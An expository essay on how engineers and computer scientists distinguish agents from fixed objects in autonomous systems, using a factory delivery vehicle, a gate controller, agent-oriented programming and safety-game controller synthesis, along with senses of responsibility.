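# What makes a system component an agent rather than a fixed object

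## What do engineers mean by an agent and an object?

An autonomous system is a machine, or a group of machines, that carries out a task with little or no human intervention while conditions around it change. Engineers who describe such systems divide the components into agents and objects. An agent takes the initiative and chooses actions to reach or maintain certain conditions, which are its goals. An object is a component whose behaviour the development team takes as given, and whose state other components can change. The division helps engineers organise their design work. It also matters for responsibility, because deciding who is responsible for a machine's decision requires knowing which part made it and who controlled that part.

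Harel, Marron and Sifakis's *Autonomics* (2020) uses the running example of a driverless vehicle that carries packages across a factory floor and the yard outside. The vehicle's motor, its cameras and the steering mechanism that turns the front wheels to a desired angle are objects. Its route planner is an agent. The planner works out how to get a package from the loading bay to the paint shop, and finds another way when a truck blocks the usual one. *Autonomics* calls for a common engineering foundation for autonomous systems and begins by defining its terms. The wording differs a little in the 2019 preprint of the same title, and some of the differences are informative.

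Engineers use "system" to mean whatever a development team sets out to build. Its agents and objects should together meet system-wide goals. They run on an internal environment, which is infrastructure such as the processor, memory, batteries, operating system, communication links and database software. The external environment is everything the system might interact with, including packages, machines on the factory floor, other vehicles and people. Harel and colleagues count people as key entities in any external environment because people are unpredictable and have the authority to change what the system does.

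Objects have states. The planner can change the state of the steering, one object can change the state of another, and a state can change for internal reasons, as when a motor overheats. Agents monitor objects, act on them and coordinate with other agents. The vehicle might have a single agent for everything, or separate ones for scheduling work, planning routes, controlling travel, gripping and carrying. An agent can also be a whole autonomous system that contains other agents.

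Under the 2020 definition, any of these counts as an agent because the team designed it as part of developing the system and because it is "proactive", with specific goals that may change as it runs. Proactive ordinarily means acting without waiting for an outside call or trigger. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for what an agent does to keep itself in working order. For example, a car adopts the goal of recharging when its battery drops below 15 per cent. In this narrower sense, even a clever detour around a truck is reactive behaviour.

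The definition of an agent therefore mixes a fact about a component's history (who built it) with a fact about its behavior (it pursues goals). The delivery vehicle example looks tidy because the vehicle meets both criteria, but another component could meet only one.

### Given and settled

Harel and colleagues define objects as components whose "programmed behavior is not affected during system development". An object is fixed in this sense. The vehicle's engineers pick a motor from a catalogue, bolt it in and write code around it, but they don't change how it responds to current. The preprint has "behavior" without "programmed". The added word probably helps, because a motor pulling a heavy vehicle behaves differently from the same motor on a test bench, while its built-in way of responding stays the same. The word is also slightly awkward, because a simple motor has no program.

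A component is fixed, in this sense, relative to a particular team. The people who build the vehicle treat the camera as an object, while the camera manufacturer's own engineers, who wrote and rewrote its exposure control, treat it as the system under development. Harel and colleagues add that the development team typically does not build the objects, and in the preprint they describe such parts as "OEM-made", meaning made by an outside equipment manufacturer. A components list that marks the camera as an object therefore records how the work is divided between teams, not a property of the camera itself.

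People who call a machine fixed often mean that its designers worked out every response before anyone switched it on. A thermostat is fixed in this sense. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) describes its controller as an automaton with two modes that switches the heating on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. The controller always uses the same rule to set its output from the room's temperature.

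Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, call such a controller "static". Lift controllers and traditional flight controllers are also static. Engineers can build a static controller when they can work out every possible interaction between the device and its environment. This is practically impossible for chess, so a chess program has to compute a policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does, during the game.

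Sifakis models the environment as a set of states, with some moves that the agent controls and others that it does not. A plan has to avoid the bad states whatever uncontrolled moves occur, and still allow the agent to reach its target. If the model is finite, an algorithm can compute a controller that contains every plan that works, and engineers can install it before start-up. If the model is infinite or too complex, the agent has to look a limited number of steps ahead from its current state, often with the help of partly prepared plans. Some systems combine the two approaches. In an automatic train shuttle, a controller computed beforehand usually handles safety, while the shuttle computes other commands as it runs, to adapt to the load and keep passengers comfortable.

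Here, a component is *given* if the team does not change its behaviour, and *settled* if its designers fixed every response before start-up. The delivery vehicle can include components that are both, only one, or neither.

| | Settled before start-up | Changes or works out its behaviour while running |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the team | Motor, steering mechanism | Bought-in camera unit whose recognition software keeps learning |
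| Built by the team | Routine that sounds the horn, waits three seconds and reverses out of the bay | Route planner |

The learning camera unit is an object by the 2020 definition, because the team did nothing to its programming. Yet it may classify a forklift differently in June than it did in May. Software updates from the supplier have the same effect without any learning. Sifakis and colleagues observe that automatic updates to autonomous vehicles' critical software break the rule that a product must not change after certification. A team that takes a component as given has therefore decided only not to change the component itself, and the component may still change in other ways.

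The reversing routine is the opposite case. It doesn't fit well into either of the two kinds of component in the 2020 definitions. It is a poor fit for an object because the team wrote every line, and a poor fit for an agent because it has no goals that change and takes no initiative. In the 2018 scheme, Sifakis calls the thermostat an automated agent that is not autonomous, since it has an explicit controller for a fixed set of goals and doesn't need to interpret what it senses. Automated means that a machine works without a human; an autonomous machine also interprets its situation and selects among goals and plans. The reversing routine could be classified the same way as the thermostat.

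### Who built it, or whether it computes

Sifakis's earlier scheme distinguishes agents from objects differently. It defines objects as "physical dynamic systems without computation capability". Agents are computing systems with a mission or a service to perform, and they can partially observe the objects and change their states. In a football match between robots, the players are agents and the ball is an object, regardless of who made it. Chess pieces are also objects.

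The two definitions classify a bare motor and a home-built route planner the same way, but they give different answers for a camera with built-in software that adjusts its own exposure and perhaps marks the pedestrians in each frame. The camera is an object under the 2020 definition, because it arrived ready-made and the team left its program alone, but not under the 2018 definition, because it computes. The classification of the steering mechanism may also depend on the definition if it contains a small processor that compares the actual angle of the wheels with the desired one and corrects the difference. The 2019 preprint's list of objects in the vehicle's external environment includes a website from which the vehicle may download software updates, even though a website does nothing except compute.

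Both distinctions are reasonable. An inspector can find computing ability by opening a component up, and it doesn't change when the component changes hands. But it has become less useful for sorting parts because suppliers now put processors into almost everything, which makes nearly every component an agent and no longer separates the planner from the camera. Sorting by authorship separates them well and lets a project manager see which parts the team can still alter, but it reveals little about what a part does.

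Later definitions mostly no longer depend on who made the component. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, describe objects as "usually" dynamic physical systems, which softens the 2018 wording, and define an agent as a subsystem that monitors objects, acts on their states and pursues a mission made up of goals. Standards bodies also define an agent by what it does. FAME's *Artificial intelligence agent (AI agent)* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of terms for automated transport, reproduces the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an AI agent as anything automated that senses its surroundings, reacts to them and acts to reach its goals. A planner can meet this definition whether it was bought or built in-house.

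An older tradition in software also classified components by their behavior. Programmers who build systems out of many cooperating agents distinguish the agents from the "artifacts" that the agents use. *Integrating Industrial Artifacts and Agents Through Apache Camel* (2020), which describes a framework called CArtAgO, separates the two by autonomy. Agents are the active part of the system, while artifacts offer operations and behave predictably. An artifact can be a piece of software, regardless of who wrote it. Compared with this tradition, the 2019 and 2020 definitions are unusual in stressing the development team, and that emphasis creates a difficulty that the papers themselves note.

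### Components bought "as is"

In a footnote in both versions of *Autonomics*, Harel and colleagues write that they ignore whether an existing component incorporated "as is" should count as an agent or an object. They also set aside a related question about agents that belong to other systems nearby, such as an autonomous manufacturing machine on the same factory floor. The machine's makers see it as full of agents, but it might be only an obstacle to the delivery vehicle.

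It was reasonable for a paper about foundations to put this question aside, but it is the main question for a firm that buys its route planner complete from a supplier. Under the plain definitions at the start of this section, the planner is an agent because it takes the initiative, chooses among routes and pursues goals, and it is also an object because the firm did not design it and cannot alter it. The same is true of a language model that a company buys and connects to its other software.

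Labeling a component an agent or an object affects how engineers check it. They check a motor against its data sheet, which lists how much torque it delivers at a given current, and can then stop thinking about it. No data sheet lists what a planner will do in every state of every yard, so a team that treats the planner as an object, like the motor, skips the work of examining how it behaves in different states.

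The planner's goals may also differ from its buyer's. Harel and colleagues imagine a chemical plant owner who would like the vehicle to drive carefully past a stop sign without stopping when a delivery is very urgent. The manufacturer, however, may have programmed the planner to obey the law strictly, to reduce its own liability. Whoever buys a complete planner accepts someone else's ranking of urgency against legality, possibly without knowing there is one, whereas the buyer of a motor accepts a set of physical limits. If the vehicle stops at the sign and the chemicals arrive too late, the plant's owner and the manufacturer may disagree about who was responsible.

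### Senses of responsibility

Engineers may also mean different things by "responsibility". Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish several senses of the word in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest kind of responsibility. Something is causally responsible for an accident if it was a cause, even if it was not the only or most important one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Suppose the vehicle hits a worker, and the planner's route across a walkway, worn brakes and a wet floor were together enough to produce the collision. If removing any one of these conditions would have left the others insufficient, each was a cause, and the wet floor is causally responsible just as the planner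 is.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they caused it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems don't meet the second condition because they cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers conclude that AI systems are not morally responsible because they lack consciousness or understanding. On their account, a company can be morally responsible, but only because it consists of people who can be.

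Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and accept the consequences. The site manager who has to tell an inquiry why the vehicle was running at shift change is accountable in this sense, even if she did nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues use the term more strictly, calling a person morally accountable only if the outcome was theirs and they deserve blame because they fell short of a moral duty or a standard of care. For Sifakis, a responsible agent must be accountable, act with intent, understand the norms that apply to it and bear the consequences. He thinks no current AI system qualifies. Punishment would only lower a score in a value system that the developers had made up, and jailing a machine would be pointless.

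Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment for harm. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. A claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Companies are legal persons and can be liable, but Porter and colleagues point out that AI systems are not legal persons anywhere.

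In their framework, causation is necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but not sufficient for either. In practice people confuse the three so readily that, as Porter and colleagues report, NHS England guidance advises patient-safety investigators not to use the word "cause" at all, because of its association with blame. When the three are kept separate, the motor and the route planner have the same status, since either can cause a collision and nobody can properly blame or sue either one. They differ mainly in what the people involved could foresee. An engineer can usually say what a motor will do at a given current, but may have had no way of knowing which route the planner would take.

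## How does an agent differ from an object in a computer program?

Programmers use the words "object" and "agent" differently from the engineers of the delivery vehicle. A software object is a unit of a program that bundles data with the operations that other parts of the program may perform on it. The test that Harel and colleagues apply to a motor is whether the team takes its behaviour as given. Most software objects would fail this test, because development teams usually write their own.

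Suppose the delivery vehicle has to pass through a motorised gate. A software object for the gate holds data, such as the gate's position, and operations called methods, such as opening and closing. The data is private, so other components can't set the position to "open" directly, but any of them can call the public method that opens the gate.

```
object Gate
    private position = CLOSED
    public open():
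        position = OPEN

gate.open()        # a line in the route planner
```

Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes an object as controlling its state but not its behaviour. Once a programmer has made a method public, other components can run it at any time. Programmers have to make some methods public, because otherwise they couldn't build a system out of objects.

The gate agent below contains the same gate object, but it also runs continuously, reads its own sensors and keeps an inbox of requests.

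```
agent GateAgent
    goals: nobody is hit; no vehicle waits
    private gate = new Gate
    private schedule
    repeat forever
        read sensors
        if delivery_due(schedule) and walkway_clear
            gate.open()              # nobody asked
        for each request in inbox
            if request is OPEN and walkway_clear
                gate.open()
                reply "opened"
            else
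                reply "refused"
```

The route planner can now only send a request to open the gate, which the gate agent refuses if someone is on the walkway. The gate agent also opens the gate without a request shortly before a scheduled delivery.

### Who decides

For Wooldridge, the main difference between an object and an agent is who decides whether an action happens. The component that calls an object's method makes that decision, whereas an agent decides for itself whether to act on a request. He repeats a slogan he had heard, "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." *Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), describes agents as "objects with attitude".

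In the example, saying that a component "decides" to open the gate means only that the condition for opening it is in that component's code. If the gate opened onto a worker, an investigator would look for the faulty condition in the route planner's code for a plain object, or in the gate's own code for an agent.

Wooldridge also explains that a component's ability to refuse is useful when different organisations build the parts of a system. A team that builds a whole program can assume that its objects serve a common goal and that calls between them are legitimate, but separate organisations cannot. If a security contractor runs the gate and a logistics firm runs the vehicle, opening the gate may suit the firm but not the contractor.

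In *Objects and Agents*, an ADTmag article for software developers, James Odell presents agents as a further step in a long process of moving control into smaller and smaller units of software.

| Unit of software | What controls its data | What makes it run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | The programmer | The system's operator |
| Subroutine | Values supplied from outside | A call from outside |
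| Object | Its own methods | A message from outside |
| Agent | The agent | The agent |

Odell sums up the last row by describing agents as objects that can say "No" as well as "Go". His example is a set of paint booths at General Motors. The factory posts details of each unpainted car or truck where all the booths can read them. A booth that has nearly finished its current job looks through the list and bids for the next one, and it bids more if it is already spraying the right colour. If a booth breaks, the others pick up its work, whereas someone would have to recompute a central plan immediately. However, this system makes it difficult to predict which booth will paint which vehicle.

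The ADTmag article acknowledges that a programmer can write an object that refuses a message. But object-oriented programmers normally treat a refusal as an error, while agent programmers treat it as an ordinary outcome. FIPA, a standards organisation for agents, requires an agent to handle every message it receives, but counts refusing as a way of handling one. The people who write the other components therefore have to plan for refusals. For example, whoever writes the route planner has to allow for the gate staying shut.

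### Four properties and a payroll program

Researchers in the 1990s expected more of an agent than the ability to refuse. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, list four properties:

- autonomy: the agent works without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly people, in some kind of language
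- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, and doesn't only respond to its environment

Wooldridge and Jennings call this the weak notion of agency. Many AI researchers hold a stronger one, in which designers also describe or build the agent using concepts usually applied to humans, such as belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings acknowledge that the matter is unsettled, and report computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is as embarrassing for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" is for AI researchers.

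The gate agent has all four properties of the weak notion to some degree, although its social ability is limited to two possible replies. Pro-activeness is the hardest to define, because in one sense every procedure has a goal. Wooldridge points out that a programmer writes a procedure with a pre-condition, which has to hold when the procedure starts, and a post-condition, which is the goal and should hold when it ends. For the gate's opening method, the pre-condition might be that the motor has power, and the post-condition that the gate is open.

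This kind of goal-directed behaviour works as long as its assumptions hold and the goal is still worth reaching. In a busy yard, a worker may step onto the walkway while the gate is moving, or the factory may cancel the delivery. A plain procedure would carry on, but an agent should notice and stop. It shouldn't react to every small change, though, or it would never finish anything. Wooldridge thinks it is easy to build a purely goal-directed system or a purely reactive one, but that balancing the two is hard and still essentially an open problem.

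An agent's ability to refuse requests matters less than the slogan suggests if the components' goals never conflict. Wooldridge and Jennings's optional attributes of agents include benevolence, the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals and so always try to do what others ask. From the route planner's side, a benevolent gate agent would behave much like a gate object that sometimes fails.

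Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, consider defining an agent as something that acts autonomously and rationally, but object that the definition is too loose because one could consistently describe a transistor in those terms. They also consider requiring agents to be "high-level" systems that reason with symbols. This would exclude transistors and software objects, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed impressive tasks without such reasoning.

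Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to separate agents from ordinary programs with a single definition. They first reviewed about ten existing definitions and checked several against a payroll program. One textbook defined an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If reading input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. IBM's definition required "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program would be independent enough if it started itself on a certain day of the month.

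Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program, which reads the hours people worked and calculates their pay, doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally affect what it reads later, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts from a menu fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be an agent. Both spell checkers do the same task, so the task can't be what makes a program an agent.

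These tests are useful but easy to get around. A payroll program could run all year, pay everyone on the last day of each month, and read back the running tax totals it stored the month before. It would arguably pass both tests, depending on whether its own files count as part of its environment, yet few people would think it much more of an agent than the original. The phrase "its own agenda" doesn't exclude it either, since Franklin and Graesser allow designers to supply a software agent's goals. They accept that their definition has fuzzy boundaries and even counts a thermostat as an agent.

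They also treat agency as relative to an environment. A robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a place without light. So a component can stop being an agent without any change inside it.

### Beliefs and commitments

*Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) turned the stronger notion of agency into a way of writing programs. The state of Shoham's agents consists of "mental" components, chiefly beliefs, capabilities and commitments, each precisely defined, whereas an ordinary object can hold any data. An ordinary object can also receive any kind of message, but agents' messages come in fixed types, such as informing, requesting, offering, promising and declining, which Shoham borrowed from the philosophical theory of speech acts. The designer can also impose constraints on agents, such as honesty and consistency, that ordinary object-oriented programming lacks.

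Shoham built a simple language called AGENT-0 to try this out. The programmer lists what the agent can do, what it believes at the start, and the rules under which it takes on new commitments. One of his sample rules commits the agent to any action requested by someone it believes to be a friend. The software that runs the program, called the interpreter, then repeats two steps at regular intervals:

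1. It reads new messages and updates the agent's beliefs and commitments.
2. It carries out the commitments whose time has come.

Before adding a commitment, the interpreter checks that the right message has arrived, that the agent's current beliefs and commitments satisfy the rule, that the agent is capable of the action, and that it has not committed itself to refrain from it. The programmer of a gate agent could therefore replace the loop shown earlier with a single rule that commits the agent to opening the gate when a vehicle asks and the agent believes that the walkway is clear. The interpreter would handle the other steps.

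Shoham gives the example of an imaginary car plant, where a welding robot called Calvin promises in the morning to weld ten car bodies for Alfred, who handles regular orders. Later, Brenda, who handles special orders, asks Calvin to commit to welding four more of her cars that day. Calvin declines because six of Alfred's cars are still waiting. Brenda asks Alfred to release Calvin from its promise, but he refuses. She then appeals to the program that coordinates the plant, which orders Calvin to weld two of her cars and then as many of Alfred's as time allows. Later that afternoon, Calvin detects that it is low on lubricant and, without being prompted, asks when the next lubrication is due.

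In the car plant, the agent receiving a request doesn't always decide what happens. Calvin can decline Brenda's request, but it can't overrule the coordinating program. In Shoham's scheme, the agent owed an obligation may cancel it, but the agent that owes it can't do so on its own. An agent can still change its own decisions freely, because Shoham defines a decision as an obligation to oneself.

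AGENT-0 is also limited as a model of an agent that pursues goals. Shoham deliberately left motivation out of the mental state, and an AGENT-0 agent can commit only to actions it can carry out directly, not to reaching a condition that requires planning. It also believes everything anyone tells it. The delivery vehicle's route planner, by contrast, receives a destination and works out how to get there. Shoham's agents keep promises, while the 2020 engineering definition is about components that pursue goals, and a component could do either without the other.

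### How a cup becomes an agent

In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) present a hierarchy based on goals that runs from the simplest entities to the most autonomous. They define attributes as perceivable features and actions as events that change the environment. An entity is an object when it is described as a set of attributes and a set of actions. All known entities count as objects, including people and robots.

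In Luck and d'Inverno's account, an object becomes an agent when it adopts a goal or when someone ascribes one to it. A goal is a state of affairs to be achieved. An empty cup on a desk is only an object. When Luck pours coffee into it, the cup serves his goal of storing coffee and becomes his agent. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one in any inner sense.

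An agent becomes autonomous when it can generate its own goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences rather than particular states of affairs. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may produce the goal of robbing a bank.

| | Goals | Motivations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral object | None | None |
| Server agent | Supplied by others | None |
| Autonomous agent | Generated from its motivations, or adopted from others | At least one |

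The paper also specifies how an autonomous agent picks its goals. The agent has motivations M, current goals C, and a stock G of goals it knows about. A function e(M, C, S) gives a number for how much achieving a set of goals S would serve its motivations. The agent looks for a subset S* of G such that e(M, C, S*) ≥ e(M, C, S) for every other subset S of G, and adds S* to its current goals. Luck and d'Inverno describe a factory robot with three motivations, which they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. The robot normally generates goals to fit tyres to cars, but it may switch to recharging when its power runs low, and it can generate the goal of pausing when it is in danger of overheating.

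In this scheme, the same thing can be an object at one moment and an agent at another. The delivery vehicle's motor is a neutral object while the vehicle is parked and unused, a server agent while the planner uses it to get a package to the paint shop, and a neutral object again afterwards. Two observers can also disagree about whether something is an agent. Suppose a customer leaves a half-full cup of tea on a café table. A waiter who thinks she is still drinking it will treat the cup as her agent and leave it, while a waiter who thinks nobody wants it will clear it away. Under the development-based definition, by contrast, the motor gets a label when the team chooses it and keeps that label.

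The changing labels are useful because they show who is relying on a thing. Luck and d'Inverno imagine that an office-mate is using the cup as a paperweight. Someone who wants it for coffee could persuade her to release it, share it with her, or take it. Taking it ends its role as her agent and risks a conflict, so Luck and d'Inverno recommend negotiating first. An autonomous agent must itself be persuaded, because it adopts another's goal only if doing so serves its own motivations.

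Calling a cup an agent stretches the word. Franklin and Graesser note that "agent" can mean one who acts, or one who acts in place of another with permission, and they argue that anything that acts for another must first be able to act. Luck and d'Inverno keep the idea of serving another but drop the requirement to act, so a cup can be an agent even though it does nothing. A definition that requires initiative would exclude the cup. Luck and d'Inverno's autonomous agents are much closer to what other researchers call agents.

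Andrea Omicini, Alessandro Ricci and Mirko Viroli's "agents and artifacts" model handles cups more naturally. Like the CArtAgO framework described earlier, it separates agents from artifacts, which are passive tools, so a cup is an artifact. Another artifact might be a map of blocked routes that several delivery vehicles read and update. When a planner marks a road as blocked, the map always accepts the entry, and it never searches for blocked roads itself. The list of unpainted cars at General Motors would also be an artifact. Luck and d'Inverno would call the map an agent while a planner uses it, but for Omicini and his colleagues it remains an artifact, because artifacts are meant for agents to use. This is tidier for a design document, although it doesn't record who is depending on the map at a given moment.

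### Are agents only objects with more features?

Object-oriented programmers often saw nothing new in agents, and their case is stronger than the agent researchers' slogans suggest. An ordinary object has no thread (independent sequence of execution) of its own, so its methods run only when another component calls them. But programmers can give an object its own thread. Wooldridge quotes a definition of such "active objects" as ones that "can exhibit some behaviour without being operated upon by another object". He accepts that an active object is essentially an agent, except that it may lack the flexible mix of reactive, pro-active and social behaviour. The ADTmag article adds that Java and the design notation UML had recently gained event listeners, which let objects respond to events as well as to calls.

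Actors are even harder to distinguish from agents. Hewitt's Actors formalism describes a program as modules that send each other messages, and each module handles incoming messages in its own way. An actor can therefore ignore or refuse a request. Shoham uses "object-oriented programming" to mean this formalism, and he presents agents as a specialised version of it. Wooldridge and Jennings report that mainstream computer scientists see the weak notion of an agent as a natural development of concurrent objects. A programmer could write the gate agent as an actor with very little change.

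Programmers can even move the decision into a plain object. They only have to add a condition to the gate's public method:

```
public open():
    if walkway_clear
        position = OPEN
```

This gate object now rejects some calls without using an agent language. Wooldridge concedes that people can implement agents this way with object-oriented techniques, but argues that this kind of autonomy is not part of the basic object-oriented model. The model also doesn't specify how to combine initiative with timely reactions, so programmers who want these features have to design them themselves.

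Odell replies that people can write object-oriented programs in C, which has no special support for objects, but few would conclude that C++ and Java are pointless. In his view, agents likewise provide a better level at which to describe and design certain systems. The yard's designer can think about requests, refusals and promises, and leave the threads and message queues to a lower layer. Agents can be made of objects, as the gate agent is, just as objects are made of procedures.

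Shoham writes that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". A component is an agent because someone has chosen to analyse and control it in mental terms. One could describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent but unhelpful, because we already have a simpler mechanical account. Shoham doesn't think the choice is arbitrary. To justify calling part of a machine a belief, he asks for a precise theory of belief, a demonstration that the part obeys the theory, and evidence that the theory is useful for analysing or designing the machine.

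He gives the example of researchers who studied networks of processors and found themselves reasoning that one processor did not yet "know" that the network was working again. They defined knowledge in terms of the possible states of the whole network and used the definition to prove things about how the processors communicated. In principle they could have written everything in terms of processor states, but the statements would have been complicated and hard to follow.

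The reply about levels of description is a good answer to the complaint that agents add nothing, but it concedes a lot. If agency depends on how someone chooses to describe a component, a firm can relabel its gate controller from "object" to "agent" without changing any code, and the gate will open on the same occasions as before. The new label can't move responsibility from the firm to the gate, or from one supplier to another. Where the code checks the walkway, however, doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words. An engineer can find the check by reading the program, or by telling the gate to open while a dummy stands on the walkway.

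## How does each interact with its environment?

Suppose a stack of boxes blocks the aisle that the delivery vehicle normally uses to reach the paint shop. An agent, such as the automated forklift that put the boxes there, can change the stack's state. So can another object, such as a leaking pipe that softens the cardboard. The stack can also change spontaneously, by sagging under its own weight.

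The vehicle's agents can move the boxes with the gripper or coordinate with the forklift. Sifakis's 2018 scheme expresses coordination as rules, each with a condition and a command. One sample rule makes two vehicles exchange speeds whenever the distance between them falls below a set limit. A rule can also change an object's state in the same step, as when the forklift hands the vehicle a package. Agents can also coordinate without messages by changing surroundings that other agents later sense, as ants do.

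A component must do more than sense and respond to be an agent in this sense. The steering mechanism may measure the angle of the wheels and correct it many times a second, but it does this the same way whether or not the aisle is blocked. Harel and colleagues make a similar point about "sense, decide, act" loops in control software. Such a loop alone can't get a vehicle through a busy yard, though engineers sometimes call it autonomous.

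### Five functions and a blocked aisle

Harel and colleagues call behaviour autonomous if it combines five functions with little or no intervention from people or other systems. Sifakis's 2018 list is nearly the same, except that he uses "reflection" for what the later paper calls "model update".

Perception takes raw signals from cameras, radar, microphones and radio links and outputs the type, state and, if possible, identity of each thing nearby. In the aisle, the output might be "stack of boxes, stationary, four metres ahead, full width".

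Model update receives this description and revises the vehicle's running model of its surroundings, which includes a map, the positions of things on it, and some account of how they behave. In the model, the aisle changes from open to blocked. A chess robot only has to update the positions of pieces on a board that stays the same, but a yard vehicle may have to add things that its map never contained. It also has to update its model quickly, because a person walking past may be nearly three metres from where a two-second-old model places her. Each vehicle models only the part of the yard it can observe, so two vehicles' models may disagree.

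Goal management receives the updated model and picks the goals that apply now. Sifakis divides goals into critical ones, such as never hitting anyone, and best-effort ones, such as saving battery power, and gives the critical ones priority. With the aisle blocked, the vehicle might keep the goal of delivering by ten o'clock and drop the goal of saving power. Planning then takes the selected goals and uses the same model to compute commands for the motor and steering. A plan can also contain messages to other agents, such as a request that the forklift move the boxes. If goals conflict, the vehicle can rank them, pursue several plans at once while it puts off the decision, or ask a person.

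Self-adaptation monitors the other four functions and adjusts them over time. If boxes block the aisle every Monday morning, it can raise the estimated travel time for that aisle and pass the new estimate to goal management. It can also add or remove goals. Harel and colleagues imagine a vehicle that discovers an important user can't travel and arranges on its own to bring people or objects to that user.

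A system's final action can hide an error in an earlier function. Harel and colleagues describe a test in which engineers place two posts barely further apart than the vehicle's width. The vehicle may drive between them correctly even though its perception software has misclassified one. Engineers who watch only the driving will record a success, so they also need to inspect what the software registered.

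Other systems can also take over some of the vehicle's functions. If the vehicle meets an object that it can't recognise, it might send a picture to a server. The server may reply with the object's name and leave the vehicle to apply its own rules, or it may do the planning itself and reply with instructions. A person can also intervene. Harel and colleagues ask how a worker could quickly and naturally tell the vehicle to go round by the handicap ramp behind building C. Whether the vehicle should use the ramp depends on what else can happen there.

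### Planning as a game

Sifakis divides actions into controllable ones, which the agent triggers, and uncontrollable ones, which are changes in the environment. A planner can then treat the situation as a game against the environment. The workers in the yard are not really opponents, but Cassez, Larsen and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers* that designers treat the environment's actions as adversarial because a controller should be correct however the environment behaves.

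Suppose the vehicle is at a junction called Start. It can enter Narrow, a tight aisle that leads straight to the paint shop, or Ramp, a longer route through an automatic door. The paint shop is called Target, and a collision is called Bad.

| State | What the vehicle can do | What the environment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Enter Narrow, or enter Ramp | Nothing relevant |
| Narrow | Drive to Target | A worker steps out, which leads to Bad |
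| Ramp | Drive to Target | The door closes, which sends the vehicle back to Start |
| Target | Stop, with the delivery complete | Nothing relevant |

The planner first removes Bad, then every state from which the environment can force the vehicle into Bad. It removes Narrow because a worker may step out before the vehicle gets through. It keeps Start because the vehicle can choose Ramp, and it keeps Ramp because at worst the door sends the vehicle back to Start. No other state needs removing, so Start, Ramp and Target remain.

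*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) gives the general form of this procedure. The planner computes the attractor, which is the set of states from which the opponent can force a visit to Bad. It first finds the states where the opponent can do this within one move, then within two, and so on until the set stops growing. Here the attractor contains only Bad and Narrow. The vehicle stays safe if it starts outside the attractor and always chooses moves that keep it outside.

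The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states can be enormous. If a planner represents the yard with 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is open, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and each added fact doubles that number. This is why planners for complicated environments look only a limited number of steps ahead.

The surviving plan is to take the ramp and try again if the door closes. It is safe, but does it get the package to the paint shop? Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, in *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers for Timed Systems*, a paper from 1995, give a way to check. Let δ(q, σ) be the set of states that may follow when the vehicle issues command σ in state q, including any result of interference by the environment. For a set of states P, define

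π(P) = {q : for some command σ, every state in δ(q, σ) is in P}

So π(P) contains the states from which the vehicle can force its way into P in one step. To find the states from which it can force an eventual arrival at Target, the planner starts with the empty set W₀ and repeats

Wᵢ₊₁ = {Target} ∪ π(Wᵢ)

until nothing changes. The first round gives W₁ = {Target}. Ramp doesn't join in the second round, because driving from Ramp may end at Target or at Start, and Start is not in W₁. Narrow doesn't join either, because driving from there may end at Bad. The set therefore stops growing at {Target}, and no plan can guarantee that a vehicle at Start will arrive.

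Sifakis's 2018 method still accepts the ramp plan, because a plan only has to avoid Bad and leave a way to reach Target. It doesn't have to guarantee arrival, and the vehicle never reaches Target if the door closes every time.

Researchers in automated planning call a plan strong if it succeeds whatever the environment does. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but it can still reach the goal from every state it might lead to. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) explains that such a plan will almost surely succeed under an assumption called fairness, which rules out an endless run of the same bad outcome.

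Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, distinguish two versions of this assumption. Under stochastic fairness, every possible outcome of an action has a probability above zero, even if that probability is unknown. If the door closes on half of all attempts, independently each time, the chance that the vehicle is still waiting after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024. If it closes on 99 per cent of attempts, the vehicle still arrives with probability one, but it needs 100 attempts on average. A proof that the vehicle will eventually arrive therefore doesn't guarantee that the paint will arrive on time.

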